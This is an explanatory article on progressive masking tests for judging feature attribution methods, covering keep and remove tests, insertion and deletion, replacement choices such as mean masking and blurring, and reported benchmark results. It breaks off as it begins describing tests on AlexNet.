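# Progressive Masking Tests for Judging Feature Attributions

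## Feature attributions and why they are tested by masking

A feature attribution divides the credit for one output of a machine-learning model among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Each feature gets a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing these scores, and the methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Progressive masking tests are one way to choose between them. A tester hides features in order of their scores, records the model's output at each step, and summarises the curve as a single number.

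### Classifiers, logits and softmax

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "car". Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the outputs are mostly right, without anyone writing rules for recognising a cat. Even the people who trained the network usually don't understand how the finished weights allow it to recognise one.

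An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. At the far end comes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A higher logit means more evidence for that class. A final step called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they don't change if all three logits fall by 2. Hiding part of a picture may therefore lower the "cat" logit without changing the "cat" probability.

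### Signed scores on an image and on a table row

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. A positive share is evidence for the class and a negative share is evidence against it. In an image of a handwritten 3, for example, the middle horizontal stroke scores positively for the class "3", and so does the empty area on the left, where an 8 would have ink. For the class "8", the middle stroke is still positive but the empty area is negative. An attribution is therefore specific to one output, and it can give empty areas as much weight as ink.

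The same idea works on a row of a table. In their review of the field, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, apply it to a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its recipe and age. (The output here is a quantity and not a class score, but the attribution works alike.) For one mix the network predicts low strength. The low cement content and the below-average age push the prediction down, and a large amount of blast furnace slag pushes it part of the way back up. The scores come from approximating the model $f$ by a straight-line function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$:

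$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \left[\nabla f(\tilde{x})\right]_i \,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

Each term is a slope multiplied by the feature's difference from its reference value. In an invented example, if predicted strength rises by 0.1 units per extra kilogram of cement, and this mix has 80 kilograms less cement than the reference mix, cement scores −8. A feature scores zero if its value equals the reference value, or if changing it doesn't affect the model's prediction.

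### Six methods and how their scores differ

A straight-line approximation is too crude for a deep network, and the methods that people actually compare are different attempts to do better.

The input gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, measured at the given input. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the feature accounts for the whole output.

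Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the flat example, starting from $x' = 0$ gives the feature its full score of 1.

Shapley values come from game theory. Features are added to the input one at a time in random order, and a feature's score is the average change in the model's output when it is added. The number of model runs needed for an exact calculation doubles with each additional feature, so SHAP, the usual toolkit, relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

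Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output drops. Its maps are as coarse as the patches, and a patch can score close to zero if an intact duplicate appears elsewhere.

RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that left it visible. When the output is a probability, these averages cannot be negative, so RISE cannot mark evidence against a class.

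In an image network, Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still has a spatial grid. It adds up that layer's feature maps, weighting each by its average gradient, and sets negative values to zero. It then stretches the result to the size of the image. This produces a smooth blob, whereas Integrated Gradients would produce a fine speckle of positive and negative pixels.

Some of these methods disagree even on a model with two features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with an all-zero reference both give each feature ½. Occlusion with zeros gives each feature 1, since setting either one to zero makes the output zero, so the scores add up to twice the output. If the reference input for Integrated Gradients moves to (1, 0), the scores become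 0 and 1. All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different things about the same model.

The disagreement is large on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Masking tests depend on the ordering, so this disagreement directly affects their results.

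Some attribution methods also hide features, as the tests do. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, occlusion and RISE, work by simulating the removal of features. Occlusion and RISE replace removed features with zeros, while SHAP averages over values drawn from data. Such methods may well have an advantage in a masking test, especially if the method and the test hide features in the same way.

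### Why there is no answer key

We can't settle the disagreement by comparing each attribution with the correct explanation, because nobody knows the correct explanation for a network trained on ordinary data. As Samek and colleagues point out in their review, writing it down would require an expert who already understood how the network reaches its decisions, and then there would be little need for an attribution.

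Measuring how much of an attribution falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object is a poor test, because the network may rely on pixels outside the outline. Bach and colleagues deliberately avoided this test, and one of their experiments shows why. They took 1,011 threes and 983 fours from a standard collection of handwritten digits and flipped pixels from black to white or white to black, starting with the highest-scored pixels that were not part of the digit. The network's score for the correct digit fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. Someone checking the attribution against an outline of the digit would have counted those blank pixels as mistakes, even though the network depended on them. In photographs, context outside the object can also be evidence, such as sky for an aeroplane on the ground or bottles for a dining table.

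A map can also look right but have little to do with the model. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces crisp, convincing outlines, looked much the same as before.

Faithfulness is therefore distinct from plausibility. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses a definition of faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility is the extent to which the explanation matches what a person would expect or find reasonable. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a network recognises cows by the grass, an attribution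 that highlights the cow is plausible but unfaithful, and one that highlights the grass is faithful but implausible.

Many uses of attributions require faithfulness. A clinician may use an attribution to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to find the spurious feature behind an error. In the United States, a lender who turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and if those reasons come from an unfaithful attribution, the applicant receives a false account of the decision. However, the definition of faithfulness allows for different measures. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common formal measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so any single test measures only one version of faithfulness.

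### The idea of a masking test

A masking test treats an attribution as a prediction about the model and checks whether it holds. If the scores are right, hiding the highest-scored features should change the output most, and hiding features with scores near zero should change it little. In the digit experiments, the model's score for the true digit fell sharply when Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-scored pixels first, wherever they lay, and only slowly when they began with pixels scored near zero. The tester needs only the model, some inputs and a ranking of the features, usually with a random ranking for comparison, and no human labels of what matters. The test's weakness is that hidden features must be replaced with something, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

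Researchers often call the value that replaces a hidden feature the "baseline", but the same word also names the starting point of Integrated Gradients. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes that starting point as an informationless input, such as a black image or an image of noise. "Replacement" is a clearer name for the first and "reference input" for the second. Both can occur in one experiment. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) computed attributions against an all-zero reference input and then tested them with a blurred copy of the photograph as the replacement. A blurred image can also be the reference input, as in *Attribution in Scale and Space*.

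Researchers developed these tests mostly on images. Pixel flipping, the 2015 procedure of Bach and colleagues, suits images of digits because nearly every pixel is close to pure black or pure white. They warned that photographs would need more care because a grey box hides a flower well but not a grey road or a koala's fur. Later that year, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues; journal version 2017) extended the procedure to colour photographs under the name region perturbation. Samek and colleagues overwrote squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, up to 15.7% of the image. On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, the LRP ranking lowered the class score more than rankings from two older methods, though several of the experimenters had also invented LRP. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues, who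 introduced RISE, proposed two tests. Deletion removes the top-ranked pixels from the image, and insertion adds them to an empty or blurred one. Lundberg and colleagues built a larger suite for tabular data in a paper on tree-based models, which circulated in 2019 and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. The suite has separate keep and remove tests, and separate rankings by positive, negative and absolute score. In 2021 Hesse and colleagues adapted four of those tests to photographs, replacing each masked pixel with the matching pixel of a heavily blurred copy.

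## The keep and remove tests, step by step

A keep test starts with every feature hidden and restores the features, highest-ranked first. A remove test starts with the intact input and hides the highest-ranked features first. Each test produces a curve of model outputs, and the area under the curve is the attribution's score. Because the values assigned to features can be positive or negative, features can sensibly be ranked in three ways: most positive first, most negative first, or largest absolute value first. Each ranking can be used in a keep test or a remove test, giving six tests.

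### The procedure

For one input and one attribution, the tester works through five steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Choose a grid of fractions, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
3. For each fraction, build a partly masked copy of the input. In a keep test, that share of the features, taken from the top of the ranking, keeps its real values and all the others take their replacements. In a remove test, the top-ranked features take their replacements and the others keep their real values.
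4. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
5. Average the recorded outputs into an area.

The tester then repeats this on many inputs and averages the results. The tester does not recompute the attribution after hiding the first few features, so the ranking stays fixed even though the model may rely on different features by then.

If the outputs at $m+1$ evenly spaced fractions are $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_m$, the usual formula for the area is the trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines:

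$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}$$

The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so the area is the average height of the curve and has the same units as the output. If a model predicts house prices in dollars, the area is also in dollars. Some papers add up the outputs instead. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) point out in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that this doesn't change how rankings compare if every curve runs all the way between the intact input and the fully masked one. All the rankings then share the same two endpoints, so the two totals differ by a constant.

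The tests also need a rule for breaking ties, since some methods give many features a score of exactly zero. The original code for these tests, in SHAP, adds a tiny random number to each score. The random numbers come from a fixed seed, so the order of tied features is arbitrary but repeatable.

### Formulas for the six tests

Let $D$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ keep their real values and all other features take their replacements. Then $v(D)$ is the output on the intact input, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with everything hidden. Three sets describe the top of each ranking:

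- $P_k$ contains the $k$ features with the highest scores, leaving out any with a negative score.
- $N_k$ contains the $k$ features with the lowest scores, leaving out any with a positive score.
- $A_k$ contains the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores.

The notation $D \setminus P_k$ means every feature except those in $P_k$. In the test names, K and R stand for keep and remove; P, N and A indicate the ranking; and M stands for masking.

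| Test | Curve, for $k = 0, 1, \dots, n$ | Good attribution gives |
|---|---|---|
| KPM | $v(P_k)$ | high area |
| RPM | $v(D \setminus P_k)$ | low area |
| KNM | $v(N_k)$ | low area |
| RNM | $v(D \setminus N_k)$ | high area |
| KAM | accuracy with $A_k$ kept | high area |
| RAM | accuracy with $A_k$ removed | low area |

KPM first restores the features that push the output up, so the curve should rise early. RPM first masks those features, so the curve should drop early. KNM and RNM apply the same procedures to the features that push the output down.

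KPM never adds features with negative scores to the kept set. If an attribution gives positive scores to 20 of 60 features, the curve changes over the first third of the axis and then stays flat. KPM therefore tests signs as well as order. If an attribution gives a small positive score to a feature that actually lowers the output, KPM adds that feature, which lowers the rest of the curve. Similarly, KNM is uninformative for methods without negative scores, such as RISE applied to a probability. Apart from features that score exactly zero, $N_k$ is always empty, so the curve is a horizontal line at $v(\varnothing)$ regardless of the attribution.

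The absolute tests, KAM and RAM, track the model's accuracy over a set of test inputs, with each input masked according to its own ranking. They can't use the raw output because a ranking by absolute value mixes features that raise the output with features that lower it. The curve would go up and down, and neither a high nor a low area would indicate a good attribution. If the attribution is good, the model should get most answers right when only a few features are kept, and many wrong when those same features are hidden.

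### The benchmark of 2019

The six tests come from work on tree-based models, which predict by passing an input through a series of yes-or-no splits. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, a fast algorithm for computing exact Shapley values in these models, and compared it with other methods on 21 metrics. Three of them cover running time, how closely the scores add up to the model's output, and whether the method guarantees consistency. (A consistent method never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.) The other 18 come from running each of the six masking tests with three ways of hiding a feature.

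Each masking test used eleven fractions. The researchers trained ten models on different splits of the data, averaged the curve over 100 test samples for each model, and took the area under the averaged curve. They left out tests that retrain the model, which they thought could be misleading in certain situations.

The three ways of hiding features give different estimates of the model's average output over all inputs that share the kept features' values. This average is the natural substitute for the model's output when a tester knows only those values.

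Mean masking, the simplest method, replaces each hidden feature with its average in the training data. This gives the right answer for a linear model with independent features, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$ and $x$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the average output is 1, but mean masking gives $f(0) = 0$.

Resampling fills the hidden features with values from a random training row, repeats this 100 times and averages the outputs. It gets the $x^2$ example right and doesn't need the model to be linear. It still assumes that the features are independent, since it chooses each row regardless of the kept values.

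Imputation drops that assumption. It fills in the hidden features $H$ with their most likely values given the kept features $K$, on the assumption that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\hat{x}_H = \mu_H + \Sigma_{HK}\,\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\,(x_K - \mu_K)$$

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the tester keeps one, whose value is 2. Mean masking sets the other to 0, producing a pair of values that almost never occurs, while imputation sets it to 1.98. Lundberg and colleagues were thinking of medical records, where careless masking can produce a patient with a normal hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) who is marked as anaemic. But they acknowledge that with imputation, an attribution can score well by crediting a feature the model barely uses, if that feature helps to reconstruct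 one the model does use. Imputation also needs a good estimate of the covariances, so according to the notes in the SHAP code, there should be many more training rows than features.

TreeExplainer ranked first overall among eight explanation methods, across three types of model and three datasets: records of patients with chronic kidney disease and two synthetic datasets. Some caution is warranted because the people who designed the 18 masking tests also invented TreeExplainer. The published chart also rescales each metric so that the worst method gets the lowest colour and the best gets the highest, so it doesn't show whether TreeExplainer won by a lot or a little.

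### An example with four features

In an additive model, each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. In this example, four features contribute +4, +2, −1 and −3 for one input. The output is 0 with every feature hidden, so the full output is 4 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 2. The attribution matches these contributions exactly, and the tester hides or restores one feature at a time.

| Test | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Area |
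|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPM | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.75 |
| RPM | 2 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −2.75 |
| KNM | 0 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −3.25 |
| RNM | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.25 |

For KPM, the trapezoid rule gives (2 + 5 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 4.75. All four curves are flat after two steps because there are only two features of each sign.

Suppose another attribution gets the signs right but swaps the two positive features, so that the +2 feature comes back before the +4 feature. The KPM curve becomes 0, 2, 6, 6, 6 and its area falls to 4.25. KNM and RNM don't change, because they don't depend on the order of the positive features. If the attribution instead swaps the two negative features, RNM falls from 5.25 to 4.75 and KPM doesn't change, so a tester who ran only KPM would miss any mistake in the order of the negative features.

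The absolute ranking is +4, −3, +2, −1. Keeping features in that order produces outputs of 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2, and removing them produces 2, −2, 1, −1 and 0. This zigzag makes the raw output useless for KAM and RAM. If the model is a classifier that answers "yes" when its output is above zero, and "yes" is correct, then its answers over the first four points of the remove test are right, wrong, right and wrong. We learn very little from one input, so we have to average over many to get a usable accuracy curve.

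### Linear and additive models

In a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, it is easy to work out what the tests measure. Replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i x_i - w_i r_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

and leaves every other term alone. The best possible ranking for a masking test is therefore the ranking by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and it depends on the replacement. Take the concrete mix from the previous section, and suppose that it has 200 kilograms of cement while the average mix has 280. With the mean as the replacement, cement contributes −8 as before, but with zero as the replacement it contributes 0.1 × 200 = +20. The same feature in the same model belongs at the bottom of the ranking in one test and possibly at the top in the other.

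The keep and remove tests are also tied together, and for this the model only has to be additive. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, where the $g_i$ can be any functions of one feature, and let $\delta_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(r_i)$ be the contribution of feature $i$. Keeping a set $T$ and hiding everything else gives

$$v(T) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in T} \delta_i$$

Removing $T$ and keeping everything else gives

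$$v(D \setminus T) = v(D) - \sum_{i \in T} \delta_i$$

When we add the two, the sums cancel, leaving $v(T) + v(D \setminus T) = v(D) + v(\varnothing)$. Setting $T = P_k$ shows that the KPM and RPM curves add up to the same number at every step, so their areas do too. The argument for $N_k$ is identical:

$$\text{KPM} + \text{RPM} = \text{KNM} + \text{RNM} = v(D) + v(\varnothing)$$

In the example, 4.75 − 2.75 and −3.25 + 5.25 both equal 2, which is the full output plus the fully masked output of 0. This sum doesn't depend on the attribution, so if one attribution beats another by half a point on KPM, it must also beat it by half a point on RPM. On an additive model, running RPM as well as KPM therefore adds no information, but running RNM as well as KPM does.

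The same algebra shows why the correct order gives the best area. A feature that comes back at step $j$ counts for half of that step and all of the later ones, so its contribution enters the KPM area with a weight of $(n - j + \tfrac{1}{2})/n$. In the example, the weights are 3.5/4 for the first feature and 2.5/4 for the second, and 4 × 0.875 + 2 × 0.625 is 4.75 again. The weights fall at each step, so the largest contributions should come first. Hama and colleagues prove this for additive models in general, and add that Shapley values therefore give the best order for these models. Swapping two neighbours in that order lowers the area by the difference between their contributions divided by $n$, which is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 here. In an image with tens of thousands of pixels, the effect of one swap would be far too small to see.

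A keep test and a remove test can therefore disagree about two attributions only if features interact. In the product model of the previous section, where $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), keeping or removing either feature alone gives 0, so the two curves add up to 0 in the middle instead of 1. The identity holds for the logit of a logistic regression, which is additive, but not for its probability, which isn't. The best order is the same for both, as Hama and colleagues show, because a higher logit always means a higher probability. The identity doesn't apply to KAM and RAM, because accuracy doesn't add up over features even when the output does.

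### The same tests on synthetic data

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) made early use of the benchmark outside tree models, in a setup that closely fits this algebra. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, they proposed expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs drawn from the data. They evaluated it with all 18 masking tests on synthetic data with 60 features. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the quantity to predict is a linear function of the features, and features within some groups of three have a correlation of 0.99. They trained on 900 samples and tested on 100.

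Here are their scores with mean masking. Erion and colleagues chose the signs so that a higher score is better in every column, including those for the remove tests.

| Method | KPM | RPM | KNM | RNM | KAM | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 3.731 | 3.612 | 3.615 | 3.759 | 0.906 | 0.897 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.667 | 3.539 | 3.543 | 3.687 | 0.905 | 0.872 |
| Gradients | 0.096 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
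| Random | 0.033 | −0.053 | −0.012 | 0.034 | 0.593 | 0.400 |

The gradient does almost as badly as a random ranking on the four signed tests but respectably on the two absolute ones. The linear case shows why. In a linear model, the gradient of feature $i$ is $w_i$, while the feature's contribution under mean masking is $w_i$ times the distance of $x_i$ from the mean. Since $x_i$ is below the mean about half the time, the gradient has the wrong sign about half the time. Its size is still informative because features with large weights tend to matter whichever side of the mean they are on. Expected gradients reduces in a linear model to exactly $w_i$ times the distance from the mean, which is the best ranking KPM allows, so its good results here are expected.

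The results also show the tie between keep and remove tests. Subtracting RPM from KPM in each row, which undoes the change of sign, gives between 0.06 and 0.13 for all four methods, even though KPM itself ranges from 0.03 to 3.73. RPM therefore repeats KPM's measurement to within about a tenth of a point.

Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of the 18 tests, losing only the keep-absolute test with imputation (0.919 against 0.920). Erion and colleagues report $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$ from a binomial test, which is the chance of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. That calculation assumes the results are independent, but all 18 come from the same data and the same attributions. On a nearly additive model, half of the signed tests also nearly duplicate the other half, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The lead on KPM was less than 2%. On a second synthetic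 dataset, with 60 independent features, expected gradients came first or tied for first on every test, again by a small margin (4.096 against 4.055 on KPM).

The random rankings show how much the masking method matters when features are correlated. In the keep-absolute test on the correlated data, a random ranking scored 0.593 with mean masking and 0.715 with imputation. Imputation can recover a hidden feature from its near-copies, so even a bad choice of features to keep preserves much of the information. The independent data has no near-copies, and imputation did not raise the random ranking's score there (0.470 with mean masking, 0.438 with imputation).

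### Differences in signs, starting points and accuracy

Sign conventions differ between papers, so readers need to check them before comparing scores. Lundberg and colleagues describe RPM as a curve that a good attribution lowers. Erion and colleagues report RPM and KNM so that larger is better, so their table would show the four-feature example's RPM of −2.75 as +2.75 and its KNM of −3.25 as +3.25.

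They also describe KPM differently, as a test that starts with the intact input and masks features from the least positive to the most positive. In the example, the features are masked in the order −3, −1, +2, +4, and the outputs are 2, 5, 6, 4 and 0. The area is then 4.0, compared with 4.75 under Lundberg and colleagues' rule that negative features are never present. If an attribution mistakenly swaps the two negative features, the area stays at 4.75 under that rule but falls from 4.0 to 3.5 in this version, because this version masks every feature in turn.

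"Accuracy" in the absolute tests has meant several things. For a classifier it can be the share of correct answers, but a list of metric names in a copy of the SHAP code has ROC AUC instead, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. This area is separate from the area under the masking test's own curve. The synthetic data of Erion and colleagues have a continuous target, so their KAM and RAM must use some measure of fit. One of their remove-absolute scores is 1.019, which is impossible for a share of correct answers but would make sense as one minus a slightly negative $R^2$.

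The SHAP library still includes the tests. *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, a notebook in its documentation, uses the SequentialMasker routine to run all six on two models, one that predicts house prices in California and one that predicts income from census records. The signed tests track the predicted price or the logit. The absolute tests track loss, which is squared error for the prices and log loss for the incomes. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Loss rises as the model gets worse, so a good attribution should now give a low raw KAM curve and a high raw RAM curve. DEEL-AI's documentation for Xplique, another explanation toolkit, likewise warns that a low deletion score is good if the test tracks accuracy and bad if it tracks loss.

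The notebook hides features by drawing values from the training data, as the resampling tests did, and takes the area under or over the curve depending on the test. It sorts the methods mainly by a separate measure, explanation error, and shows the six masking tests alongside because no single metric captures everything. The benchmark code is still changing. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, from 28 May, fixed incorrect calls to the measures in one of the benchmark files, so it helps to give the version number with any score from the library.

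### Insertion and deletion

Researchers who work on images usually talk about insertion and deletion, the two tests from the RISE paper. Insertion is a keep test and deletion is a remove test, but both use a single ranking of all the pixels and run until every pixel has switched. If the attribution has no negative scores and the replacement is the same, insertion is the same test as KPM and deletion is the same as RPM. If the attribution has negative scores, insertion continues after KPM stops and adds the pixels that lower the output. In the four-feature example, insertion gives the curve 0, 4, 6, 5, 2 and an area of 4.0.

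The area under the insertion curve is the same as in the KPM of Erion and colleagues, which starts with the full input and removes the least relevant features first. Call the features a, b, c and d, from most to least relevant. Insertion produces inputs that contain nothing, then a, then a and b, then a, b and c, and finally all four. KPM produces the same five inputs in reverse order, so the model gives the same five outputs and the area is the same, whether or not the features interact. Deletion produces all four, then b, c and d, then c and d, then d, then nothing, so it shares only the two endpoints with insertion.

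These two relations are easy to confuse. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state that the area under the insertion curve equals one minus the area under the deletion curve if both use the same masking. They measure the similarity between the model's outputs on the masked and original inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the deletion curve as one minus this similarity. Their text describes deletion as removing features in decreasing order of relevance, but their formula keeps the top $d - i$ of $d$ features at step $i$, which removes the least relevant first. Their identity therefore relates a path to its reverse, and it holds for any model. For deletion in the usual sense, which removes the most relevant features first, such an identity holds only if the model is additive. For other models, the two tests can give different verdicts.

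In practice, the insertion score wouldn't determine the deletion score even for an additive model, because testers often use different replacements in the two tests. Møller and colleagues follow the RISE paper's standard of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. A pixel's contribution, $g_i(x_i) - g_i(r_i)$, then has a different $r_i$ in each test, so the sums over the kept and removed pixels no longer cancel.

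Signed scores also make the deletion order ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey define deletion as removing features in decreasing order of attribution, but in the caption of their diagram the order is by decreasing attribution magnitude. The two orders are the same when all scores are positive. In the four-feature example, where the attribution is exactly right, deleting by signed score gives outputs of 2, −2, −4, −3 and 0 and an area of −2.0, while deleting by magnitude gives the earlier zigzag and an area of −0.25.

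Hama and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring from a straight line between the two endpoints of the curve. For insertion they subtract the area under the line from the area under the curve, and for deletion they do the reverse, so larger is better for both. The line in the example runs from 0 to 2 and has an average height of 1, so insertion scores 4.0 − 1 = 3 and deletion by signed score gives 1 − (−2.0) = 3. In an additive model, the two scores are always equal and a random ranking scores zero on average. When features interact, a random ranking can average above or below zero on either test alone, but the insertion and deletion scores together still average zero.

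## Using a blurred copy of the image as the mask

Mean masking makes some sense for tabular data, where the average cement content of many concrete mixes is itself a plausible cement content. But a pixel position in a photograph has no fixed meaning, as a table column does. The pixel in row 100, column 150 may show part of a dog's ear in one photograph and part of the sky in the next, so its average over a large collection is a dull mid-tone, much like the average of every other pixel. A patch of that colour stands out in most photographs. Mean masking also hides pixels unevenly. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a pixel already close to the average hardly changes, so its information may survive.

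A pixel's neighbours are a far better guide to its value than the same position in other photographs, which is why many testers use a local average instead. They blur the whole image once, before the test begins, and then copy pixels from the blurred version wherever the mask says so. If $x(u)$ is the original colour of pixel $u$, $b(u)$ is its colour in the blurred copy, and $m(u)$ is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, the model receives

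$$\tilde{x}(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + \big(1 - m(u)\big)\,b(u)$$

Every image therefore has its own replacement values, and the fully masked input is a blurred photograph instead of a blank one.

The usual blur is Gaussian. Each pixel of the copy is a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the weights fall off with distance along a bell curve:

$$b(u) = \sum_{v} g(v-u)\,x(v), \qquad g(d) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\|d\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

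The constant $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. Sigma ($\sigma$), measured in pixels, sets how fast they fall with distance. A neighbour at distance $\sigma$ has 61% of the central weight, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has 14%. The bell curve never reaches zero, so software sets the weights to zero outside a square whose width is called the kernel size. Papers often give only sigma, but a small kernel can change the result a great deal.

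### From learned masks to the insertion test

The idea of hiding by blurring goes back to Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They were designing an attribution method, and their masks came from a search. In what they called the deletion game, the search looks for the smallest hidden region that makes the score $f_c$ of a class collapse:

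$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\|\mathbf{1} - m\|_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after masking, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for hiding more pixels. In a matching preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is masked. The two games resemble the remove and keep tests, except that the region comes from a search instead of a ranking.

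Fong and Vedaldi tried hiding parts of the image with a constant colour, random noise and a blur with $\sigma = 10$. The search tended to find odd patterns that happened to confuse the network instead of covering the object. In one photograph of a pole, a search that used a constant colour left the pole uncovered and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi preferred the blur because constants and noise produce such marks more easily, since they can create strong colour contrasts.

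Their masks can take values between 0 and 1, which set the width of the blur at each pixel. (The printed formula uses a width of $\sigma_0\,m(u)$, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps. The rest of the paper only makes sense with $\sigma_0\,(1 - m(u))$.) A half-masked pixel gets a narrower blur rather than an equal mix of the sharp and blurred images. In a masking test, every pixel is either fully visible or fully hidden, so the two methods give the same result and one blurred copy is enough.

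Fong and Vedaldi also used blurring to check an attribution from a competing method, which had highlighted the rear bumper in a photograph of a truck. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the "truck" probability from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper could hardly have been the main evidence for the class.

Blurring remained unusual among attribution methods. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues 26 methods, of which only Meaningful Perturbations and its successor, Extremal Perturbations, hide features by blurring. Blurring became more common in tests of attributions, helped by the insertion test in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018).

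Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred image because pixels returned to a blank canvas can form misleading shapes. If the first pixels form an oval on plain grey, the network may classify it as a balloon. A blurred image has few fine details and doesn't surround the returning pixels with such sharp edges. The researchers also report that blurring gave higher scores for all the methods they compared.

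For deletion they kept using zeros, arguing that the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible and that blurring a small region doesn't help. A good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and from what little the blur leaves.

This reasoning is open to question. If the network still recognises a goldfish after a small patch has lost its detail, then it didn't need that detail, which is a useful finding for a tester who wants to know what the network relies on. On the other hand, a deletion curve that barely moves can't separate good rankings from bad ones. Using a different mask for each test doesn't seem to have determined the ranking of methods in the paper's own comparison. On ResNet50, a widely used image network, RISE scored 0.727 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on randomly masked copies, was second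 (0.694 and 0.122), followed by Grad-CAM (0.677 and 0.123) and occlusion with a sliding window (0.662 and 0.142). Both tests put the four methods in the same order, and they did so again on a second network, VGG16.

### Four of the six tests on AlexNet

Hesse and colleagues ran their tests on the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used an ordinary version of AlexNet, an early image network, and a version without bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums.

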